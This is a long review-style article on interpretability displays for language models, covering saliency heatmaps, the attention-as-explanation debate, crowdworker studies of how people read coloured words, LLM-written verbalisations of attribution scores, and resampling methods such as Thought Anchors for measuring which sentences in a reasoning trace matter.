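The full grid quickly becomes too large to display. A trace of 15,000 tokens has about 112 million pairs of an earlier and a later token, and attention weights produce one such grid for every head. A better compromise is to let the reader select a few words of the answer and colour the input for those alone. For a reasoning model, the designer must also choose whether to colour the question, the trace or both. R1 had already written several times that Betty needs $5, so a heatmap for the final "5" might mostly highlight those earlier statements.

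The colours depend on the method, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives the example of a model that continues "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are". Three gradient-based methods coloured the sentence differently. To compare methods, Ding and Koehn checked whether nouns that agree with the verb, such as "companies" with "are", scored higher than nouns that don't. They expected the reverse when the model chose the wrong verb form.

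On newspaper sentences, the plain gradient passed this test 55% of the time for a transformer, about as often as random scores would. Integrated gradients passed 73% of the time, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered inputs, passed 84% of the time. Integrated gradients did better than SmoothGrad for an older type of network, so the best method may depend on the model. The test also assumes that a model relies on the same nouns as a grammarian, which is reasonable for verb endings but hard to extend to a maths problem.

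### The dispute over attention

Before large language models, many researchers presented attention heatmaps as explanations of a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim mainly on BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions before weighting its words. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should broadly agree with importance scores based on gradients and on removing words, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

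Neither was reliably true. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM, where 1 means an identical ranking, and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suggested that the BiLSTM's correlation was lower because it mixes information from neighbouring words, so the weight at the position of "waste" may also reflect the words around it.

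Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The original heatmap for one negative review highlighted "waste", which looks like a convincing reason for the prediction. They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random also changed the prediction little in many cases. Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words seemed to determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

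Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the altered heatmaps. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead inserted new weights separately for each text, so they had not produced a working model that would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

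They backed this up with several experiments:

- They gave every word the same weight. On one news dataset this lowered F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network barely needed attention there, so altering the weights could prove little about explanation.
- They trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the heatmaps differed less than those Jain and Wallace had built for individual texts.
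- They gave the weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, it reached 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently.

The last result is good evidence that attention had learned something about which words were useful. But a word can be useful for classifying reviews without having determined a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative heatmaps exist for some tasks and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They defended attention more firmly as a source of plausible explanations, which make sense to people, and said that judging plausibility would require human evaluation.

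Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested attention heatmaps on people, using only tasks where attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that the heatmaps were unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. This counts against the common claim that heatmaps increase trust, but more trust isn't always an improvement, since a heatmap that exposed a model's poor reasons for an answer ought to reduce it.

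*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) objects on more practical grounds that methods already exist for finding the words that mattered to a prediction, so there is little reason to prefer attention for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected the debate to continue for some time, and researchers still use attention displays. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) cites both sides and uses attention to examine how models draw on source passages when writing answers with citations.

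### Attention in current language models

The 2019 experiments mostly concerned networks with a single set of attention weights, whereas a current model may have hundreds of heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows how much these heads can differ. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini model had to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two others highlighted parts of the report with no obvious connection to the question. A designer who picked one of those two, or averaged all the heads, could easily produce a misleading heatmap.

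Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how far to rely on each head:

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(s)

Here Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* pays to a piece of text *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is the learned weight for that head. The method learns the weights by removing random pieces of text from a set of training examples, measuring how the probability of the model's answer changes, and choosing the values of θ that best predict these changes. Scoring a new answer then requires no more removals.

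This method reportedly matches approaches that perform many removals for every example, with much less computation, even for models where the plain average of all heads is quite inaccurate. Using the scores to prune less important parts of the source text improved the models' answers to questions. The method also works on the sentences of a reasoning trace, so a display could highlight the steps a conclusion depended on most.

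This largely settles the practical side of the old dispute. Raw attention isn't a safe default, but attention that has been checked against the effects of removing text can produce scores that predict those effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores on models rather than readers, so a reader could still misunderstand the colours.

### How crowdworkers read the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read heatmaps over text. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word in a shade of red. They told the workers that the colours showed each word's importance to a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. The workers then rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

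Schuff and colleagues chose the colours at random, so the colours had no systematic connection with the words. If people gave long words higher ratings than short words of the same shade, the difference had to come from how they read the display. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each feature while accounting for the others and for individual habits, such as a tendency to give high ratings.

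Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the heatmap. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise. In the wallet problem, readers might therefore consider "parents" more important than "half" even if both had the same shade.

People also rated a word lower when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own colour was the same. Ratings rose gradually during the session and were lower in long sentences. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour warranted, which suggests that participants let their own view of what matters in a review affect their ratings. One person gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would be important. This is worrying because a heatmap is most valuable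 when it shows that a model relied on something that makes no sense.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, longer sentences and a fact-checking task. A third study used 60 new participants, English reviews and real scores from integrated gradients. The table lists the features that had a statistically significant effect on ratings of an ordinary heatmap:

| Feature | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
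|---|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Point in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Capitals, word position, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Besides colour, only word length affected how people read the heatmaps in all three studies. The third study did not find some of the other effects, but this is weak evidence that those distortions disappear with real scores, because each person saw only 50 sentences as an ordinary heatmap. Later work by Jacovi, Schuff and others found that neighbouring words also affect how people interpret a word's colour.

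### Corrected colours and bar charts

The third study also tested two possible remedies. One adjusted the colours in advance, making words paler if the earlier data predicted that people would overrate them and darker if they would underrate them. The other replaced the colours with a bar above each word. Every bar had the same width and a fixed top and bottom, so a long word no longer took up more of the display.

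Bar charts removed the effect of word length almost completely. Corrected colours removed the upward drift in ratings during the session, but replaced the original word-length bias with a different one just as strong. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions. People still judged words relative to their neighbours when shown bars, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed scale to prevent this.

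A bar chart is therefore a sensible choice for short texts in which word length is the main concern, but the bars would take up too much space in a long reasoning trace. The studies don't show how much harm the distortions do. No rating from 1 to 7 is correct for a given shade of red, and participants didn't have to use the heatmap to predict an output or find a mistake. A small shift in perceived importance might not change a decision unless two words are nearly tied as the most important.

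People can read a heatmap correctly even when its scores are wrong. The random colours explained nothing about any model, but a participant could still have read every shade perfectly. Readers can also misread scores that accurately reflect the model's computation, for example because they are biased towards longer words. More accurate scores won't correct that bias. Clearer bars also won't correct inaccurate scores.

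### Guessing the category from the top words

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of colour by showing people only the highest-scoring words. The study applied seven saliency methods to 100 film reviews and 100 news items that a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, had categorised correctly. Crowdworkers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original order, with dots in place of the rest. They guessed whether a review was positive or negative, or which of four subjects a news item belonged to, or answered "I don't know". Five people judged each version, and the most common answer counted.

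The experiment had 800 workers in total, half of them for these texts and half for texts that the classifier had got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified texts whose category people recognised from five words, and an overall score that combines all five lengths but gives more weight to the harder ones:

| Method | Reviews, 5 words | News, 5 words | Reviews, overall | News, overall |
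|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 79 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 75 | 65 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 73 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 56 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 61 | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 61 | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| LIME | 30 | 33 | 39.0 | 62.9 |
| Random words | 25 | 46 | 42.9 | 64.1 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the text with its activity on a baseline input, and LIME fits a simple model to the effects of changing parts of the text. Integrated gradients did best on both datasets, while LIME did slightly worse than choosing words at random. The methods also often chose different words. In a sample of film reviews, LIME and average attention shared fewer than 12 of their top 40 words.

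Showing people more words didn't always help them recognise a review's category. With integrated gradients, people recognised the category of 28 of the 100 reviews from a shorter list of words but not from some longer one. For one negative review, they were right with 5 and 10 words but wrong with 20, 30 and 40, probably because the longer lists included words such as "well". Highlighting more of a text may therefore make a correct heatmap harder to interpret.

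These scores measure how well the top words indicate a text's category to people, not how well they explain the model. A program that picked out "terrible" and "wonderful" from a word list would probably do very well on film reviews without using the classifier. LIME scored low with people, but in earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite, it came first on two automated tests, which measure how much the model's confidence falls when researchers remove the top words or keep only those words. Lu and colleagues used default settings for every method, so poor settings may also have contributed to LIME's low score with people.

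The misclassified texts could have provided a better test of whether people understand the model, but Lu and colleagues counted only the true category as correct. If a classifier mistakes a business story for a science story, a faithful heatmap should highlight the words that led it to "science", and a person who sees them should guess "science" too. When shown five words selected by integrated gradients, people recognised the true category of 50 of the 100 misclassified news items, compared with 29 for the next best method. Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may highlight words the model could still learn to use. The result could also mean that the method drew attention away from the words behind the mistake. Comparing people's guesses with the classifier's actual outputs would help to separate these possibilities.

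## Combining heatmaps with written explanations and reasoning traces

A heatmap shows which words affected an output but not why, and a written explanation gives reasons that the writer may have invented. Designers combine the two mainly by describing a heatmap in prose, colouring the sentences of a reasoning trace by their effect on the answer, or placing a model's own explanation beside scores computed without it. When the prose and the colours highlight the same words, readers will tend to treat the match as confirmation, but whether it is depends largely on where the prose came from.

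### Turning five scores into a sentence

Suppose a classifier rates the film review "clever premise but painfully slow" as negative. Positive scores count towards that rating and negative scores count against it:

| Word | clever | premise | but | painfully | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A faithful description would be: "'Slow' counted most towards the negative rating, followed by 'painfully', while 'clever' counted against it." A reader can check every part of this against the table. It leaves out two words, and Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, measure such omissions with a figure they call coverage:

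coverage = total size of the scores of the words mentioned ÷ total size of all the scores

Ignoring minus signs, the five scores add up to 1.00 and the three words mentioned account for 0.85 of that.

A more fluent version might read, "The classifier rated the review as negative because the slow pace bored the reviewer, which outweighed the clever idea." This names two of the right words and gets their directions right, but the scores give no evidence that the classifier considered pace or boredom. A classifier that reacts to "slow" wherever it appears, even in praise of a slow-burning thriller, could have produced the same five scores. The table doesn't support even the modest claim that "painfully" made "slow" sound worse, because separate scores don't show how two words act together.

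The added cause might be true. Someone could test it by putting "slow" into a favourable review, or by replacing "slow" with "it drags" and checking whether the rating stays negative. But readers can't tell from the wording which parts of the sentence came from the scores and which the writer added.

### Templates and GPT-3.5 compared with heatmaps

Feldhus and colleagues compared two ways of describing heatmaps in words, using integrated-gradients scores for BERT classifiers of film reviews and news items. Their template method searches for single words, groups of nearby words and unbroken phrases with high scores, then inserts the best candidates into handwritten sentences. This prevents invented words or causes, but the output is repetitive. In the other method, they gave GPT-3.5 the text with a score in brackets after each word and asked it to explain the classifier's prediction.

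Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics evaluated explanations for 80 reviews and 120 news items. They saw each text with one kind of explanation and guessed what the classifier had predicted. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how helpful the explanation was and how easy it was to understand. For the reviews, another format showed words picked out by a separately trained program.

| Result | Heatmap | Extracted words | Template | GPT-3.5 prose |
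|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: classifier's output guessed correctly | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Reviews the classifier got wrong | 74.5% | 58.4% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| News: classifier's output guessed correctly | 79.8% | – | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News items the classifier got wrong | 70.2% | – | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness, reviews | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Helpfulness, news | 5.26 | – | 4.65 | 5.63 |
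| Ease of understanding, reviews | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding, news | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

Participants rated the GPT-3.5 prose highest on both datasets. It also led to the best predictions on reviews, but it led to the worst on news, especially where the classifier was wrong. The paper concludes that both the prose and the templates are generally easier to understand than heatmaps, but the templates scored slightly lower than heatmaps on news.

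The overall percentages are hard to interpret, because participants could read the text themselves and nobody made predictions without an explanation. The misclassified reviews are more informative because, with only two categories, anyone who gave the true label would have been wrong about the classifier every time. The explanations must therefore have led people to change their guesses.

The prose may have helped participants for reasons largely unrelated to the scores. GPT-3.5 expressed doubt about 55% of the wrong predictions on film reviews and none of the correct ones. If a participant sees that a review is favourable and reads that the prediction looks doubtful, they can work out that the classifier said "negative". On news, GPT-3.5 doubted only 23% of the wrong predictions, and even when it was right to doubt, participants still had three other categories to choose from. Feldhus and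 colleagues had removed the predicted label and close synonyms from the prose, but that doesn't remove this kind of hint. Part of the success on reviews could therefore reflect GPT-3.5's own judgement of the review.

GPT-3.5 also made outright mistakes. It once replaced "good premise" with "bad premise", which reversed the meaning. In another description, it called "group" and "growth" important, although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. It interpreted negative scores correctly in every news description but in only 72.5% of review descriptions, apparently because it confused a negative score with a negative opinion.

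Most of the features people liked were ones that the scores can't support. Eight of the participants completed a questionnaire, in which they rated the usefulness of explanations of what words are associated with at 4.5 out of 5, summaries of the text at 4.75, and numerical scores at 2.38. When asked whether the GPT-3.5 descriptions had helped them detect wrong predictions, they gave an average of 3, the midpoint of the scale.

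### Stories about loan decisions

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, went further and asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why a model had made its prediction. Most of the predictions used tabular data, such as a loan applicant's savings and employment. The feature scores were SHAP values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The research measured persuasiveness and understanding in separate surveys, and its best-known figures concern persuasiveness.

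In one survey, 66 members of the public judged the written explanations convincing in 93.2% of cases. In another, 36 data scientists did so in 77.8%. Such ratings prove little, as a survey about misclassified photographs shows. Respondents wrote their own explanation of each mistake and then compared it with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture had changed the classification once blurred, respondents found its explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. When it was given no information about what had affected the classifier, the figure was still 66.8%.

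Even the better-informed explanations included untested causes. In one photograph, a classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed its answer. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment had shown only that the cloud affected the classifier's answer.

In the survey on understanding, 68 people answered four questions with a story and four with a SHAP plot, each about a different loan applicant:

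| Question | Story | Plot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reason for the assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% | < 0.001 |
| Say how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| Make a credit decision (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

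The largest gain arose because Martens and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, which readers could match to one of the options. ReTrace's strategy question had the same weakness. The second question is a better test because it asks what the model would do in a new situation. The 16-point gain there is evidence that prose can help people without technical training, though the survey doesn't show whether a short list of the main factors would have helped as much.

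People took about 10% longer with the stories. The paper argues that the extra time was worthwhile, because accuracy rose significantly with reading time for stories but not for plots. But the estimated gain in accuracy per second was 0.00059 for stories and 0.00061 for plots, so there is no sign that time helped more with one than with the other.

A story can also be easy to understand but wrong. In the story printed for a rejected loan, the applicant lives in his own house, but the table above it lists him as a renter. Five of the data scientists complained that the stories went beyond the facts, and Martens and colleagues accept this as a limitation.

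The prompt in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) tells GPT-4.1 to identify the cause-effect mechanisms behind a prediction, which a table of scores doesn't contain. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes numerical checks of narratives against SHAP values. A program can use these to check a word, its direction or its rank, but it can't check a cause that the language model added, because there is no score to compare it with. For those additions, the paper explores measures such as perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is. But "the slow pace bored the reviewer" is predictable, so it would pass easily whether or not it was true of the classifier.

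### Measuring what a sentence in a trace changed

A reasoning trace comes before the model's output, unlike a written explanation of a heatmap, so a researcher can change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this to find the sentences with the largest effect on a model's later reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten difficult maths problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

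Their resampling method estimates the effect of a sentence S as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to the point just before S and let the model continue from there 100 times, so that each run has a new sentence in place of S.
2. Keep the trace up to and including S and let the model continue 100 times.
3. Discard the runs from step 1 in which the new sentence means much the same as S, according to a program that compares sentence meanings.
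4. Compare the final answers in the two sets of runs.

The comparison uses a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance(S) = Σₐ P(a | S replaced) × log [P(a | S replaced) ÷ P(a | S kept)]

The sum runs over all final answers *a*. For example, if the model reaches the right answer in 80% of runs with S and 30% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.58 with natural logarithms. If S instead lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, the importance is 0.53. A heatmap of these values would give almost the same shade to a sentence that raises accuracy and one that lowers it, so a designer should use different colours for the two.

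The same runs show how one sentence affects a later sentence F:

effect of S on F = P(a sentence like F appears | S kept) − P(a sentence like F appears | S replaced)

In a problem about counting the digits printed on the pages of a book, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would then write that it should go through each step again. The sentence in which the model added up its count of one digit had a negative effect, lowering by 0.22 the probability that it would later check that count.

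Resampling also captures indirect effects, since S may change a sentence that then changes F. To isolate direct links, Bogdan and colleagues kept the trace unchanged but blocked all later tokens from attending to S, in every layer and head. They then measured how much the next-token distributions changed in each later sentence, which gives a number for every pair of sentences. A third measure uses attention without any intervention. Some heads focus on a few earlier sentences, and the method scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from these "receiver heads".

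### Sentence 13

In the main worked example, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal as a check. Accuracy in the resampled runs had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply at this point.

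Bogdan and colleagues also tried the simpler method of interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer. This missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had only proposed the conversion and hadn't yet done it. *Landscape of Thoughts* similarly scores answers partway through a trace, so its maps could also miss a good plan until the model carries it out.

Across all 20 traces, the forced answers changed most at calculations, while resampling gave the highest importance to plans and expressions of doubt. Resampling gives calculations less importance because a model that has already decided what to calculate will usually repeat the calculation if someone deletes it. Colouring the same trace by each measure would therefore highlight different sentences, so a reader would need to know which measure the colours show.

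The website that accompanies the paper shows a trace as a graph. Larger nodes represent more important sentences, dashed grey lines connect sentences that affect each other, and users can hover over a node to compare alternative continuations. For the binary-digits problem, the paper also includes a grid that shows in red how strongly blocking each sentence affected every later one. Using sentences instead of tokens keeps the grid manageable, at about 10,300 pairs for a trace of 144 sentences.

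The paper describes the model in this grid as noticing a conflict between 20 and 19, rechecking its arithmetic, and discovering at sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. But the full transcript contains another argument for 20 at sentence 68 and, at sentence 71, a question about which answer is correct. The links in the grid may be real, but the written account turns them into a neater story than the trace supports, much as GPT-4 did with SHAP values.

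### How far the sentence scores can be trusted

The three methods agree only loosely. The average rank correlation between resampling and blocked attention was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, and between resampling and receiver heads it was 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues call the first two correlations substantial, given the noise and the different kinds of effect involved. The correlations were positive in almost every trace, so the methods overlap somewhat, but they are too weak for a designer to swap one method for another in a heatmap and expect readers to see the same pattern.

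The team repeated the resampling and receiver-head analyses on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the same ten problems. Plans and expressions of doubt again mattered more than calculations, but an earlier finding that the reasoning model's attention was more sharply focused than its base model's did not replicate. The repeated result on plans and doubt is useful support, although it comes from the same researchers and covers only mathematics.

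One criticism of testing a sentence's importance by removing it is that the model may restate the idea later. If a researcher removes "I should check for a leading zero" and the model writes the same thing ten sentences later, the original will seem unimportant even if the idea was essential. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this tendency to reappear resilience, and proposes counting only the runs in which the idea never returns. This better isolates the idea's effect, but a persistent idea may leave few such runs, and those may be unusual in other ways.

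*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that the blocked-attention method measures how the whole token distribution changes at a later sentence, rather than how the sentence the model wrote was affected. The method also removes one sentence at a time, so it can miss a fact that appears twice in the trace. The paper's alternative, AttriCoT, fits a causal model that can also use the results of other interventions, and it avoids resampling, which takes a lot of compute.

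Chance can also produce false highlights. If a model is right about half the time, two sets of 100 runs will differ by 14 percentage points or more about one time in twenty, even if the sentence has no effect. In a trace of 144 sentences, that means about seven false highlights. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found evidence of this problem when it selected consequential steps using half of the data and checked them on the other half. With an ordinary statistical test, only 10–37% of the selected steps met the same criterion again, and the lowest figures came from models in reasoning mode. A stricter procedure raised this to 97–99%. The check used a different measure from *Thought Anchors*, but anyone who colours the highest-scoring sentences in a trace should first repeat the measurement on new runs.

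Bogdan and colleagues found evidence that some sentences change the model's later reasoning more than others. They did not test their graph or grid on readers, so their results don't show that highlighting those sentences helps anyone understand the model or find a mistake.

### Counterfactual examples beside scores

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that shows attribution scores together with many edited versions of the input and the model's response to each. A reader who doubts a score can use it to see what happens when a phrase is missing.

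The tool uses grammar to divide the input into phrases, so that removing one usually leaves a proper sentence. In a test on 5,000 sentences, an average of 97.2% of the edited versions introduced no new grammatical errors. The user specifies an outcome to look for, such as an answer that contains a particular word. The tool then removes or replaces phrases in many combinations, runs the model five times on each version, and records how often the outcome occurs. An algorithm called KernelSHAP fits scores to these results, using a simple sum:

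outcome ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if phrase *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, φᵢ is the phrase's score and φ₀ is a constant. The phrases appear at the top of a table, coloured by score, with red for those that make the outcome more likely and blue for those that make it less likely. Each row below is an edited version of the input.

The rows show some patterns that a sum can't represent. In the earlier film review, "dull" and "boring" would each get a moderate score, and only the rows would show that either word was enough on its own.

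Cheng and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary trainee doctor who asks GPT-3.5 to choose a treatment for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection. GPT-3.5 correctly chooses nitrofurantoin. The scores highlight "burning upon urination", and the stage of pregnancy also contributes to the answer. Yet in 20 edited versions that keep both details, the model chooses the drug less than half the time. The trainee then changes the stage from 22 weeks to 38 weeks, when the drug is unsuitable. GPT-3.5 recommends it less often but still sometimes does. The colours alone would have suggested that the model used the right information, but the examples show that it did so unreliably.

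Eight people tried the tool for up to 20 minutes on a question that required several facts, and seven of them already knew about explanation methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it an average of 4.12 for helping them understand the model and 4.62 for exploring what-if questions, but only 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer. Two participants had trouble interpreting the SHAP scores. One found that removing two seemingly irrelevant phrases led the model to a wrong answer, the kind of discovery the tool is meant to support.

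The study had no comparison group, and Cheng and colleagues report no score for the accuracy of participants' conclusions about the model, so the evidence is about how useful people found the tool. LLM Analyzer doesn't display an explanation written by the model, although its examples could help a user check one.

### When an explanation and the scores disagree

Suppose R1's explanation of its answer to the wallet problem includes doubling the parents' $15, but a heatmap leaves "twice" almost uncoloured. The explanation may be false, the saliency method may have missed the word, or the colours may average over the whole answer when only the "5" depended on that word. Such a disagreement is useful because it identifies a specific claim to test, but it doesn't show whether the explanation or the heatmap is wrong.

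Changing the problem could show whether the heatmap or the explanation is wrong. If the grandparents give the same amount as the parents instead of twice as much, Betty needs $20. If the model's answer changes to $20, it is using the phrase "twice as much", so the heatmap was misleading. If the answer stays at $5, the model is not using the phrase, perhaps because it memorised the original problem, and its explanation was wrong.

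The model can't reliably predict the result of such an experiment. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked seven models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change to a given target. All but one consistently produced an edit, but many of the edits didn't lead to the target prediction. The models did especially badly on GSM8K, the collection that includes Betty's problem. The prediction also depended heavily on whether the original answer and the editing instruction were still in the input, so a tester should put the edited question into a new conversation.

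Scores aren't a reliable check either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether common interpretability techniques help AI agents predict the results of counterfactual experiments. None did, across two target models and three families of predictor. People might use the same information better, but the result is a good reason to run the experiment itself where possible.

Agreement between the scores and the prose is even easier to misread. When GPT-3.5 writes its description from a list of scores, a match shows only that it copied the scores accurately. It could describe random scores just as accurately, like the random colours that Schuff and colleagues showed to crowdworkers, but the description would not be true of the classifier. Feldhus and colleagues separate the question of whether the prose matches the scores from the question of whether the scores match the model.

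Agreement between a written explanation and heatmap scores means more if separate processes produced them, but both can still pick out the same word because it is an obvious choice. If a negative review contains "terrible", almost any explanation of its classification will mention that word, and most heatmaps will highlight it. Agreement would be more informative if the explanation cited the reviewer's name and the scores independently highlighted it, because few people would guess that the model had relied on the name.

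### Which combinations people have tested

| Combination | Test with people | Evidence on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Prose from a heatmap over text | Ten people predicted a classifier's output for Feldhus and colleagues | Yes, with mixed results |
| Stories from scores for loan data | 68 people answered questions for Martens and colleagues | Yes, though not about text or reasoning traces |
| Effect scores on a reasoning trace | None by Bogdan and colleagues | No |
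| Counterfactual examples with scores | Eight people used and rated the tool by Cheng and colleagues | Ratings only |
| A model's own explanation beside independent scores | None in these studies | No |

The two comprehension tests concern classifiers that choose from a few categories, so they provide little evidence about whether coloured traces help people understand a reasoning model. *Thought Anchors* already supplies most of the material for a direct test. Researchers could show one group the plain trace, another the trace with its most important sentences highlighted, and a third the trace with the same number of sentences highlighted at random. All three groups would then predict how often the model reaches the right answer when it has to replace a given sentence. Researchers could check these predictions against the resampled runs, and the random highlights would show whether people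 benefit from the importance scores or merely from having less text to look at.

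## Whether displayed reasoning matches the model's computation

Researchers have tested whether reasoning traces match the model's computation by deleting sentences from the traces and by planting hints. Others have built displays from the numbers inside the network instead of the trace. These displays are based much more directly on the computation, but a person or another model still has to interpret the numbers.

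### Which sentence changed which

In the deletion test that Levy and colleagues ran, participants picked the influential sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, another reasoning model with public weights, and covered 15 problems from GSM8K. With M for the sentence the model writes next and *q* for the question, the rule for an earlier sentence sᵢ and a target sentence sₜ was:

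sᵢ influenced sₜ if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

The model always output its most probable token, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, out of 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and the researchers set aside everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no errors in the ratings.

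Each question showed a trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of them changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the new sentence began. The 80 participants all had university degrees, answered the same 50 questions and could earn a bonus for scoring well.

Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, frequent use of AI and extra time on a question made no measurable difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. This majority choice was right 42% of the time according to the abstract, but 40% according to the results section, which would be ten of the 25. Random guessing would produce ten or more correct answers about 7% of the time, so even the majority vote is weak evidence of insight.

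Three of the questions show how much the items varied:

| Target sentence | How the new sentence began | Most common choice | Deletion that changed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has" | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
| "Wait, is that right?" | "Therefore, the total cost should be" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." |
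| "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same sentence |

Careful reading could have prevented the mistake in the first row, because a later line repeats that Charleston has four times as many sheep. It would not have helped in the second row, where R1 stopped to question its total when the trace opened with "Okay, let's see" but went straight to a conclusion without that opening. The majority was right in the third row, but the deletion changed only how R1 did the same calculation.

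### What the deletion test can show

The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell from a trace which sentences affected the wording of later ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether the steps in a trace are false or irrelevant to the answer. For example, R1's sums for the price of the glasses could have determined its answer even if a stock phrase at the start determined whether it checked them.

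Always taking the most probable token also makes the test very sensitive to near ties. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.41 and "Therefore" 0.40. Deleting almost any phrase could reverse that order, and the test would record a dependency even though the distribution had hardly changed. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this in *Thought Anchors* by resampling many continuations and comparing them.

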